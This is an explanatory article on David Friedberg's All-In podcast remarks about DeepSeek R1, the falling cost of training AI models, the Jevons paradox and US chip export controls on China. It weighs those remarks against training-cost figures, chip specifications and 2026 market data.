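# David Friedberg on US-China AI competition, chips and DeepSeek

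## Who David Friedberg is, and what happened in January 2025

David Friedberg is an American entrepreneur and investor, and one of the four hosts of *All-In*, a weekly podcast about technology, business and politics. Since January 2025 he and his co-hosts have often discussed competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence. They keep asking what a cheap Chinese model called R1 meant for the cost and value of AI, whether US limits on selling chips to China work, and whether models that anyone can download help or harm the United States.

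### Friedberg and his co-hosts

Friedberg started out as a mathematical programmer at the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and then worked in investment banking and private equity. He was a founding member of Google's corporate development team, where he led several of the company's largest acquisitions, according to Vator's *David Friedberg, Chief Executive Officer of The Climate Corporation*. He also worked as a product manager for AdWords, the advertising system that earned most of Google's money.

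In 2006 he co-founded WeatherBill, which sold weather insurance to ski resorts, event venues and farmers. The company narrowed its business to farming and renamed itself The Climate Corporation, and Monsanto bought it in 2013 for about $1.1 billion. (Bayer later bought Monsanto, so some profiles name Bayer as the buyer.) Friedberg then set up The Production Board, a holding company that starts and finances businesses in food, agriculture and biology. He is chief executive of one of them, the crop-genetics firm Ohalo, which breeds plants with extra sets of chromosomes. The extra sets give the plants more genes to draw on and help them grow faster. In the AgTechNavigator interview *David Friedberg* (2025), he said yields in early potato trials rose by 50% to 100% or more.

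Friedberg comes to language models as an investor and a user of technology, and his main business is seed. In the All-In episode of 31 January 2025, *DeepSeek Panic, US vs China, OpenAI $40B*, he described visiting Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the previous summer. Son told him that he funded only generative AI, predicted that Friedberg would be very successful, and walked out of the meeting.

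The All-In website lists the other hosts as Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Sacks. All three invest in technology companies, and Calacanis moderates the show. Palihapitiya had a direct interest in the chip question in 2025 through his stake in Groq, which designs AI chips.

Sacks had a government job for much of the period. Trump named him White House AI and crypto czar on 5 December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*), and he was about a week into the work when the hosts discussed DeepSeek. On 26 March 2026 he said he had used up the 130 days he could serve as a special government employee (Newser, 2026, *White House AI, Crypto Czar Says His Time Is Up*). He moved to co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. That September, Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification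 of Trump's AI agenda*, still described him as a powerful adviser with direct access to the president. In October the czar's title went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Duster, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*).

Friedberg has an official role too, though a smaller one. Fortune (2026) listed him in March 2026 among the new members of the council that Sacks co-chairs. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) list also includes Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, whose companies sell the chips at issue in the export debate. Friedberg made his 2025 remarks before this appointment.

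### DeepSeek, R1 and the fall in Nvidia's shares

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose founder also runs a hedge fund. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model that answers questions immediately. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model made by training V3 further. R1 works through a problem in steps before it answers. The main technique behind reasoning models is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to good answers. Sacks compared models like V3 to a smart PhD who replies off the cuff, and reasoning models to one who goes away and does the work.

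OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, about four months earlier. R1 was roughly as good. Sacks said on the show that a few weeks before, most people in the industry would have been surprised to hear that the second company to release such a model in full would be Chinese. He said they had thought China was six to twelve months behind on AI models, and now might say three to six.

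DeepSeek also gave R1 away. Anyone could download it, and developers who preferred to use it over the internet paid about a twentieth of OpenAI's price. Sacks thought that a free American model, or a Chinese model behind a paywall, would have drawn much less attention. That seems right but incomplete, because the number most people remember is the claimed training cost. Calacanis opened the discussion with DeepSeek's claim that it had done the work for $6 million, on only 2,000 chips, when OpenAI had reportedly spent $80 million to $100 million on training GPT-4. As Sacks pointed out a few minutes later, the $6 million covers only the final training run, but by then the comparison had already spread worldwide.

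Nvidia's shares fell 17% on Monday 27 January. The company, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train their models on, lost nearly $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Broadcom and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that manufactures Nvidia's chips, also fell, and Sacks estimated the loss across the market at about a trillion dollars. Investors feared that if a little-known company could match OpenAI with so few chips, the American giants might need far fewer than Nvidia's share price reflected.

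### Four terms

The arguments that followed turn on a few technical terms, and the hosts use some of them loosely.

A language model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Training adjusts these numbers, called weights, until the model produces useful text. The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes the file, so anyone can run the model on their own machines or alter it. R1 is an open-weight model, and within days of its release Microsoft was offering customers its own copy, even though Microsoft was OpenAI's close partner. Calacanis took this as proof that Microsoft had no loyalty.

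The developer of a **closed model**, such as OpenAI's o1, keeps the weights private, so outsiders can only send the model questions and receive answers.

DeepSeek published R1's weights and a detailed paper on its methods but not the training data, so the model was less open than the podcast's usual label, "open source", suggests. Friedberg overstated its openness further when he told his co-hosts that everything about it was "completely transparent". Sacks complained that the paper was vague about where DeepSeek got some 800,000 samples of reasoning it had used to turn V3 into R1. Friedberg also said they could run all 670 billion parameters on a desktop computer, but at one byte each these take up 670 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary machine can hold in memory. The versions people ran on their laptops were much smaller models that DeepSeek had released alongside the full one.

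**Distillation** means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer asks a stronger model a large number of questions and trains a weaker model on the answers. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so it can work on closed models as well as open ones.

In January 2025, many people suspected that DeepSeek had trained V3 on the output of OpenAI's models. Sacks said that when users asked V3 what model it was, it answered "ChatGPT" five times out of eight. He said DeepSeek might have gathered ChatGPT's answers by accident, because the web is full of them, or it might have queried OpenAI's models in bulk through the paid interface, which would have broken OpenAI's terms. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had evidence of improper use. Sacks clearly leaned towards the second explanation, but admitted that the public evidence at the time couldn't settle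 the matter.

**Export controls** are US government rules that ban the sale of certain goods abroad or require a licence for it. The government applies them to the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them because this technology has military as well as civilian uses. One example is Nvidia's H100, a chip on which American companies have trained many of their AI models. Nvidia has not been allowed to sell it to China since 2022.

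### The record of what Friedberg said

Friedberg's views on these matters survive mainly as talk, and three episodes matter most.

The episode of 31 January 2025 is the main source on DeepSeek. The guest was Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, and the hosts spent about 35 minutes on R1 and about 11 on relations with China. Sacks, the only government official on the panel, joined for the first part only. He left before the others discussed export controls, so he wasn't there to reply when Friedberg raised his doubts about the controls.

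Sacks took part in the next discussion, in All-In's *Trump vs Harvard, Nvidia export controls, how DEI killed Hollywood* on 19 April (All-In, 2025). The White House had just restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. Sacks argued for the controls at some length. Friedberg answered for about a minute and a half, and the comedian Tim Dillon then joked about invading Taiwan.

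The third episode, All-In's *The Fight Over Open Source AI, Anthropic's $1.5B Payout, NYC Socialists* (2026), is from 24 July. It is about Chinese open-weight models and followed the release of one called Kimi K3.

The wording for the two 2025 episodes comes from uncorrected machine transcripts, which identify speakers by number. Friedberg is Speaker 1 in January but Speaker 6 in April, when Speaker 1 is Palihapitiya. The labels are also sometimes wrong within an episode. At one point in January, a reply addressed to Friedberg by name is labeled with his own number. Context usually shows who is talking, but short interjections are unsafe to quote as his.

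The software also gets words wrong. It writes Groq, Palihapitiya's chip company, as "Grok", the name of Elon Musk's AI model. One of Friedberg's central remarks in January appears as "the rapper ram be the", followed by "The boat". He was almost certainly saying that the wrapper may be the moat. A wrapper is a product built on top of another company's model, and a moat is investors' slang for a lasting advantage over competitors. Friedberg was repeating a joke by the investor Balaji Srinivasan, which he then agreed with.

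It is harder to decide how much weight to give remarks made in conversation. Friedberg often makes his points as questions. His main argument about export controls in January began "Are we not kind of recognizing", and a little later he said only that he was not sure the controls solve the problem. His remark about the value of AI models began with "if". In the same discussion, Calacanis said flatly that large language models are "not worth anything", which could easily be misattributed to Friedberg because it answered a question he had asked. Friedberg was more direct in April, when he said of China's effort to build its own chipmaking industry that "they're doing it either way". That is probably his firmest statement on any of the three questions in the 2025 episodes.

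With those cautions, his positions are as follows:

1. If competition makes AI models cheap and interchangeable, most of the value will go to the businesses that use them, to companies with data that others lack, and to the wider economy.
2. China will develop its own advanced chips and chipmaking machines whether or not the United States restricts exports, and what remains uncertain is how far the restrictions slow it down.
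3. A capable model that anyone can download, even a Chinese one, is a foundation on which new companies can build.

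## What cheap training means for the value of AI

When Calacanis asked for his view of R1 in the All-In Podcast episode of 31 January 2025, Friedberg began with what it meant for investors. He said that cheap, fast training opened up a new class of investments, because making models might not be where companies create value.

Friedberg considered what would happen if models kept improving and getting cheaper, and competition commoditised them much faster than anyone expected. When a product becomes a commodity, buyers stop caring whose they get, so sellers can compete only on price, and the price falls towards cost. The profit would then have to go elsewhere, and it might go to companies that build products on top of the models, to users, or into the economy at large. Friedberg compared this with the spread of electricity in the United States, where he said the rest of the economy gained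 much of the value and the power companies didn't make a lot of money.

Later in the episode, Friedberg discussed Stargate, a vast data-centre project that OpenAI and SoftBank had just announced. He thought the week's events made it harder to believe that getting more hardware sooner would protect a company from competitors. He had long doubted that one large model should do everything, and he expected networks of small expert models, which would need less computing, to take over. He thought any lasting advantage would come from data that competitors can't get.

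### The $6 million calculation

The strength of the argument depends partly on how cheap training had really become. The famous cost figure is for V3, the model R1 is built on. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training took just under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for China. DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the total hours of chip use by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour.

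DeepSeek published the cost of R1's own training eight months after releasing the model, in a *Nature* paper by Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a longer version of the paper, also includes the cost breakdown.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
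| V3: learning to handle longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: learning to act as an assistant | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: all further training | 147,000 | $294,000 |
| Both models | 2,935,000 | $5,870,000 |

So the $6 million that Calacanis quoted for R1 was about right for the two models together, more or less by accident.

The $2 hourly rate is uncertain, and at $4 an hour the headline figure for V3 would have been $11 million. Beside the V3 total, DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries and the price of buying the chips. For R1, DeepSeek first tried its methods on a smaller model using older chips, and the cost table omits that work too. DeepSeek also taught V3 some of its reasoning by training it on answers from an internal version of R1, but V3's listed costs don't include building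 that model.

Sacks said on the show that the $6 million figure "should be debunked", though he mainly objected to comparing it with American spending. The chip-hours look believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, compared with the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

### DeepSeek's chips and the cost trend

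For a fair comparison, Sacks wanted DeepSeek's full cost, including research and hardware. He cited the semiconductor analyst Dylan Patel, who had estimated that DeepSeek and its founder's hedge fund held about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips: 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. Sacks said such a cluster would cost over $1 billion. The chips that trained V3 would be about 4% of the cluster.

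But $1 billion overstates the cost of V3, because chips last for years, the hedge fund had its own uses for them, and most of the 50,000 were H20s, which are better suited to running models than to training them. The full cost of V3, including research, must lie between the two numbers, but outsiders can't say where. Palihapitiya warned that everyone guessing had an incentive, including analysts who were bullish on Nvidia, and his stake in Groq gave him one too.

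Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, answered the panic that same week in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He used the same estimate of 50,000 chips, which he credited to Patel's firm SemiAnalysis, so his own figure of about $1 billion doesn't independently confirm what Sacks said. His argument about the trend is more useful, and it goes like this:

1. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, nine to twelve months before he wrote.
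2. The cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly fourfold a year, so an equally good model should by then have cost three to four times less.
3. V3 was worse than Sonnet, by an amount he thought equivalent to halving the training budget.
4. A model like V3 should therefore have cost about eight times less than Sonnet.

If Sonnet cost, say, $40 million, an eighth of that is $5 million, close to what DeepSeek reported. On these numbers, V3 fit the existing trend of falling training costs, and the novelty was that a Chinese company was the first to reach that cost.

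The weak point in this argument is the fourfold annual rate, which Amodei himself calls a guess. An older estimate from his team was 1.68 times a year. At that rate, the expected saving is only about threefold, and V3 would be well ahead of the trend. The older estimate is probably too low because it leaves out gains from hardware and engineering, but the conclusion still depends on a number that nobody has determined precisely. Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek.

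Even if Amodei is right, his reply supports half of Friedberg's argument, because costs that fall fourfold every year make models cheap quickly, with or without DeepSeek. The two men disagree about what happens to the savings. Amodei holds that developers spend all of them on smarter models, because extra intelligence is worth so much, and he objects to treating AI as a single product of constant quality. The comparison with electricity is weakest on this point, since a kilowatt-hour does the same work whoever generates it and did so a century ago. This year's best model can do things that last year's couldn't, so a customer may have good reason to pay more for it.

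### How mixture of experts works

Part of V3's efficiency came from a design called mixture of experts, which Friedberg used to support his case against giant models.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every token uses all of the model's weights, also called parameters. V3 has 61 layers, and in all but the first three DeepSeek replaced one large component with 257 small networks, the "experts". One of these, the shared expert, processes every token. A component called the router chooses among the other 256:

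1. The router scores each expert by how well it fits the token, which at this point is a long list of numbers, *x*.
2. It selects the eight experts with the highest scores.
3. Each of the eight processes *x*, and the layer adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
4. The next layer repeats the procedure with its own router and its own experts.

This part of a layer outputs *x* + S(*x*) + g₁E₁(*x*) + … + g₈E₈(*x*). S is the shared expert, the Es are the eight chosen experts, and the gs are the weights on those eight, which add up to one.

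V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token, about an eighteenth of the model by the count in *Assembly of Experts* (2025). A common rule of thumb makes it possible to estimate the saving. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token:

- V3 as built: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations
- A dense model of the same size: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ operations

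At DeepSeek's prices, the dense version's main training would have cost about $97 million instead of $5.3 million. That comparison somewhat overstates the savings, since a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a fairer comparison. It is a dense model that uses eleven times as many parameters per token as V3, and V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. V3's design reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token might need any of the experts, so the operator has to keep all of them loaded.

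Friedberg described the technique as taking a large model, making two copies, shrinking each one, and repeating until there are many small models, some of them experts in mathematics, or in reading or writing. DeepSeek instead started every expert in V3 from random numbers and trained them all together. Each expert is only part of a layer and can't answer a question alone. Each token goes through 464 selected experts, eight in each of 58 layers, plus the shared ones. V3 is itself a large general-purpose model, so it is poor evidence that small models will replace large ones.

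DeepSeek did train separate specialist models in subjects such as code and mathematics. It used them to write training examples for V3, so their skills ended up in the general model. Its small versions of R1 also depended on the large one. DeepSeek made them by training existing models, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, on about 800,000 examples from its work on R1.

He was more accurate when he added that the experts might not follow human categories, and that people might not understand what makes one of them an expert. The usual account is less careful. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, describes one small model for maths and another for coding. Nobody assigns subjects to V3's experts. They specialise during training, while DeepSeek adjusts the router to keep all of them in use. Subject does matter to some degree. In 16-billion-parameter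 test models, DeepSeek found that different experts were used more for different kinds of text. Such measurements show how often each expert is used, but not what it does.

### Cheap oil and the Jevons paradox

Kalanick responded to the fall in Nvidia's shares by saying that when AI gets cheap, there will be a lot more of it. Friedberg agreed and compared it to cheap oil, which he said had driven the industrial revolution in the United States by letting people build factories they had never imagined. (Coal powered the first industrial revolution, but the point about cheap energy still holds.) Sacks then brought up the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who argued in 1865 that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. According to the transcript, Friedberg replied, "That's right".

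People nearly always use more of something when it gets cheaper. Whether they also spend more depends on how much more they use. Suppose the price of some fixed amount of AI output falls from $10 to $1:

| | Before | After, weak demand | After, strong demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per unit | $10 | $1 | $1 |
| Units sold | 100 | 500 | 2,000 |
| Customers' total spending | $1,000 | $500 | $2,000 |
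| Computing cost per unit | $4 | $0.95 | $0.95 |
| Total computing cost | $400 | $475 | $1,900 |
| Left for the model's developer | $600 | $25 | $100 |

Spending rises only if use grows more than tenfold. Economists measure this response with price elasticity, roughly the percentage by which demand grows when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is above one, a price cut raises total spending. Elasticity is about 0.7 in the table's weak case and about 1.3 in its strong case.

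The last row shows how Friedberg could expect both a boom in AI and thin margins for the companies making the models. In the strong case, customers spend twice as much and get twenty times the output, but the developer keeps a sixth of what it used to because competition has pushed the price almost down to the cost of computing. Nearly all the money goes to whoever supplies the computing.

Oil is an awkward example of thin margins, though. John D. Rockefeller became the richest man in America while the price of kerosene fell, because Standard Oil controlled most refining. Falling prices hurt sellers only when they face real competition, so the effect on AI companies still depends on whether rival models are good substitutes for each other.

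### Sacks's case for the frontier and the 2026 figures

Sacks thought it was "a little premature" to conclude that building frontier models, the most capable at any given time, brought no reward. He took the Jevons paradox as a reason for companies to keep building them, since cheaper AI would make more applications worthwhile. DeepSeek was a good fast follower, because R1 had matched a four-month-old model and OpenAI was already on its successor, o3. He also expected American companies to get better at preventing distillation. He was answering the whole panel, but his argument counts more against Calacanis, who had just called language models worthless, than against Friedberg, whose claim was conditional.

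A four-month lead is worth a lot if customers insist on the best model, because the leader can charge extra for four months and then do it again with the next release. The lead is worth very little if an older model is good enough for most work.

By late 2026 customers were paying a great deal for new models. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was almost three times that of a year earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* links the rebound to demand for the company's more recent models and its business products, which is what Sacks would have predicted. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) mentions aggressive price cuts and a slowdown in Anthropic's growth as OpenAI recovered. If customers were moving between the two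 companies partly because of price, the market has some of the features Friedberg described.

OpenAI still loses more than a dollar for every dollar it takes in. Its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*). Revenue rose by about $3.3 billion, so costs must have risen by about $4.1 billion. Annualised revenue was about $50 billion in October, and *Fortune* reported in December that it had hardly changed by the end of November.

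These losses don't prove commoditisation, because the totals combine the cost of answering customers' questions with the cost of developing the next model. OpenAI could be losing money because its margins on each answer are thin, or because it earns the high margins Amodei describes and spends more than that on research.

Investors have so far sided with Sacks. In the January 2025 episode, the hosts discussed reports that OpenAI would raise money at a $340 billion valuation. By November 2026 it was raising at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion in its stock market debut. Anyone who avoided model makers because of Friedberg's reasoning would have missed a large gain, at least on paper.

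Friedberg could argue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn their money from the wrapper. When Palihapitiya said that the $340 billion was really a bet on ChatGPT as a product, Friedberg agreed and said OpenAI's business model was to compete for consumer usage. Landymore notes that Anthropic likewise owes much of its strength with corporate customers to its coding tools. But this defence makes Friedberg's prediction very hard to disprove, because the same companies own the leading models and the leading products, and it is hard to split their sales between the two.

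Nvidia, which Friedberg left off his list of likely winners, made the largest profits. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for its third quarter, double that of a year earlier, with about 93% of it from data centres (Xinhua, November 2026, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*). Its net income was $65.3 billion, or 56% of revenue. Kalanick, Sacks and Friedberg were right, and the investors who sold in January 2025 wrong, about what would happen to spending on chips, which went up as AI got cheaper. Some of the demand for chips comes from companies that, like OpenAI, spend far more than they earn, which is a reason for caution.

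Friedberg's biggest claim, that the wider economy will gain the most, is hard to check against any of these accounts. If a firm pays $20 for work that would have cost it $200, the $180 it saves isn't counted in an AI company's revenue.

### Do data centres or private data give a lasting lead?

Friedberg asked whether companies "really create much of an advantage by having all these data centers". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since published evidence that partly supports Friedberg's doubt. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in models' abilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about thirty times the number used to train DeepSeek's V3. At DeepSeek's cost per operation, 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly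 $170 million, less than 1% of the roughly $21 billion that OpenAI spent in a single quarter.

Yet Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In this model, doubling computing power with the same researchers speeds up progress by about 37%. The exponents are assumptions, so the exact figure means little, but the mechanism is plausible and fits DeepSeek too. If Patel's estimate is anywhere near right, DeepSeek had access to many times the 2,000 chips it became famous for training on.

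As for data, Friedberg said YouTube's library was probably 100 or 200 times larger than the rest of the internet combined, but he gave no source. When Calacanis objected that Google had no right to train on it, Friedberg replied that Google did have the right to much of what ordinary users had uploaded, and was using it. His other example was Tesla, which put cameras on its cars years ago and can use the recordings to train self-driving software. Better products would then bring in more data, which would sustain the lead.

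R1 is a problem for this theory, at least in mathematics and programming. Guo and colleagues describe an experimental version, R1-Zero, that DeepSeek trained without any human examples of reasoning. The reinforcement learning rewarded only correct final answers and a set format, yet the model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Guo and colleagues conclude that such training needs difficult questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough computing power. Where a computer can check the answers, a company can make much of its own training data, so a private archive is worth less. Driving is different because there is no set of correct answers for handling a busy junction, so Tesla's recordings could give it the kind of advantage Friedberg had in mind.

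## Whether chip export controls work

In January 2025 Friedberg doubted that American export controls would keep computing power from China for long.

### The rules and the chips

- **2019:** Under pressure from the first Trump administration, the Dutch government stops ASML from shipping extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to China. Chipmakers use them to print the finest circuits, and no other company sells them.
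- **October 2022:** The Biden administration bars sales of the H100. Nvidia designs the H800 to fit the rules.
- **October 2023:** The administration bars the H800 too. Nvidia designs the H20.
- **April 2025:** The second Trump administration restricts the H20, and Nvidia expects to lose $5.5 billion.
- **July and August 2025:** The administration lets H20 sales resume, three months after halting them, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Nvidia agrees to hand the government 15% of the revenue.
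- **January 2026:** The Commerce Department begins to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case. The chips pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan, so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.
- **November 2026:** A new rule extends the controls to Chinese companies that rent chips in other countries. Nvidia stops shipping H200s to China.

Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to China while it still had US approvals to do so. Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's newest chips remain off limits to China.

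The table compares the main chips, using Nvidia's own specifications and outside estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C, the leading Chinese alternative in 2025. The B200 belongs to Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200.

| Chip | Arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | Memory speed (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 |
| Huawei 910C | about 780 | about 3.2 |
| H100 and H800 | 989 | 3.35 |
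| H200 | 989 | 4.8 |
| B200 | about 2,250 | 8.0 |

Nvidia's H800 does arithmetic as fast as the H100, but its links to neighbouring chips run at less than half the speed. Sacks said in April 2025 that Nvidia had made the H800 by reducing the H100's computing power. Palihapitiya was closer to the truth when he said Nvidia had slowed the transfer of data.

Sacks was right about the H20, which reads memory about 20% faster than the H100. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's active weights from memory. For DeepSeek's V3 that is about 37 gigabytes, which an H20 could read 108 times a second and an H100 90 times. In practice, operators spread a model over many chips and answer many users at once, which makes arithmetic speed matter more. Memory speed is especially useful for running reasoning models because they write very long answers. Training depends more on arithmetic speed,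 and it would take nearly 14,000 H20s to match the 2,048 H800s that trained V3.

### Friedberg's argument about substitutes

In the January episode, Palihapitiya asked how Washington should react if the controls had a simple back door. Friedberg replied with a broader doubt:

1. When a country loses access to a product, it looks elsewhere and creates a new market. He gave the sanctions on Russia as an example.
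2. If China can't buy Nvidia's chips, it will use stolen designs and its skill at copying to build its own factories.
3. It will also find ways to copy ASML's machines.
4. This is extremely hard, but if any people in history could pull it off, it is probably the modern Chinese.

Friedberg phrased most of this as a question, then said he wasn't sure the controls solved the problem. (The transcript attributes the word "not" to Palihapitiya, but the sentence makes sense only as Friedberg's.) The point about copying came from Kalanick, who had just described how Uber's Chinese rivals copied its new features within two weeks, and later within one. Kalanick thought companies that copy that fast run out of things to copy and start to invent.

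The comparison with Russia applies better to smuggling chips than to making them domestically. Russia got around sanctions largely by buying through third countries, and it didn't build an advanced chip industry. China has a much stronger industrial base than Russia, but its task is harder because no company other than ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines.

Friedberg ended by suggesting that AI might bring such abundance that countries have less reason to fight. He gave the idea one sentence and didn't explain how it would happen. Even if he is right about the long run, governments have to decide on chip export controls before that abundance arrives, and the same chips also have military uses.

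By April Friedberg was firmer. Calacanis told him that the investors Gavin Baker and Bill Gurley thought bans would force China to make its own chips, and asked for his view. Friedberg answered that China would build its own EUV machines and chip factories whatever the United States did. He said it was still an open question whether the controls slowed China down or held back its AI.

This is a bigger change than it sounds. In January Friedberg suggested that the controls would cause China to build substitutes, which is a reason to drop them. If China will build substitutes anyway, the controls don't have that drawback, and even a modest delay is worth something. So his April position is easier to reconcile with Sacks's support for the controls than with his own doubts in January.

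Mueller argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that the United States is building the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies towards local suppliers. In January, the same argument was posed as a question. Mueller also points to China's $47 billion chip fund of May 2024 and to Beijing's efforts to steer its companies away from Nvidia, which show how determined China is and make it harder to blame American rules for the whole effort.

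### Did the shortage make DeepSeek more inventive?

Palihapitiya argued in January that constraints lead to invention. He said DeepSeek found better methods because it had to, while American companies had too much money to bother.

One was GRPO, DeepSeek's method of reinforcement learning. The standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict how well an answer will score. GRPO does without that network, which saves memory. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training rewards each according to how it compares with the rest:

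advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation

If two answers out of eight are correct and score 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6, so training makes the correct ones more likely.

His other example was that DeepSeek had worked around CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, by writing in a lower-level language called PTX. PTX is Nvidia's language too, so this didn't free DeepSeek from Nvidia. But the example still supports his claim, because DeepSeek used PTX partly to manage traffic between its H800s, whose links were slow because of the export rules. It set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication.

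So the constraint probably did shape the engineering. That doesn't mean the controls backfired, because DeepSeek published its methods and American companies could use them on far more chips. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a lab with ten times as many chips can still do ten times as much.

Palihapitiya also thought AI models would soon design chips that China could make without ASML's best machines. Groq's chip used an old 14-nanometre process. Older processes work, but they generally need more silicon and electricity for the same output, and China can spare electricity more easily than factory capacity for advanced chips. In April Palihapitiya said lack of access slows China "quite a bit". This is compatible with his earlier argument, since that one was about ingenuity and this one was about supply, but in April he clearly favoured tighter enforcement.

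### The case for delay

Amodei drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. In an essay he published that week, he argued that efficiency makes controls more important, since companies put the savings into smarter models. He expected that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. He thought China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but was unlikely to get millions. If it couldn't, the United States and its allies might take a lead that could last, because AI systems would help build their successors.

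On this view, the controls only have to delay China by a few years, if those are the years that matter. Amodei could also cite DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and had never been money.

The argument is weaker for single training runs than for other uses of chips. A run of 10²⁶ operations, Kaplan's figure, would take about 32,000 H200s three months at 40% of full speed. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less computation than that. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough for one company to finish such a run in under ten months. Under controls at this level, a Chinese company can still train a strong model, but it can run fewer experiments beforehand and serve fewer customers afterwards.

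### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks the United States should compete for the Chinese market. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding it would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The strongest version of this argument is that developers who write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, so every sale makes China a little more dependent on an American company and takes a customer from Huawei. Tim Dillon, the comedian on the April 2025 panel, reached the same conclusion, recommending that the United States keep China hooked.

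Sacks wasn't making this argument at the time. He asked opponents of the H20 restriction whether they would sell China Nvidia's best chip and, if so, whether they would sell a million or five million of them. He thought everyone draws a line somewhere, so the argument was about where. He called the EUV ban farsighted and wanted more staff for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that enforces the controls. By July, when H20 sales were about to resume, he was warning against handing Huawei the whole Chinese market. The two positions are consistent if the H20 is safe to sell, but in April he had defended restricting it because it was too good.

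Beijing doesn't want the dependence, which is a practical problem for Huang's argument. AsiaOne also cites a Reuters report from November 2026 that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia doesn't seem to need the money either, since its $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to October were about 2% of its revenue.

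### How much substitution would outweigh the delay?

Friedberg and Amodei could agree that export controls both slow Chinese AI and encourage Chinese chipmakers. They would still disagree about how large each effect is and over how many years to judge the controls.

Suppose the controls cost China *D* chips a year. Suppose they also spur its factories to make extra chips that they wouldn't otherwise have made: *s* in the first year, 2*s* in the second, and so on. China has made up its total loss after *n* years, where

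*n* = 2*D*/*s* − 1

If the controls deprive China of a million chips a year and the spur, *s*, is 100,000, China needs 19 years to make up the loss. If *s* is 300,000, it needs about six. Someone who thinks the next three years will be decisive will favour controls in both cases, but someone thinking about 2040 may not. On Friedberg's April view, *s* is zero, so China never makes up the loss.

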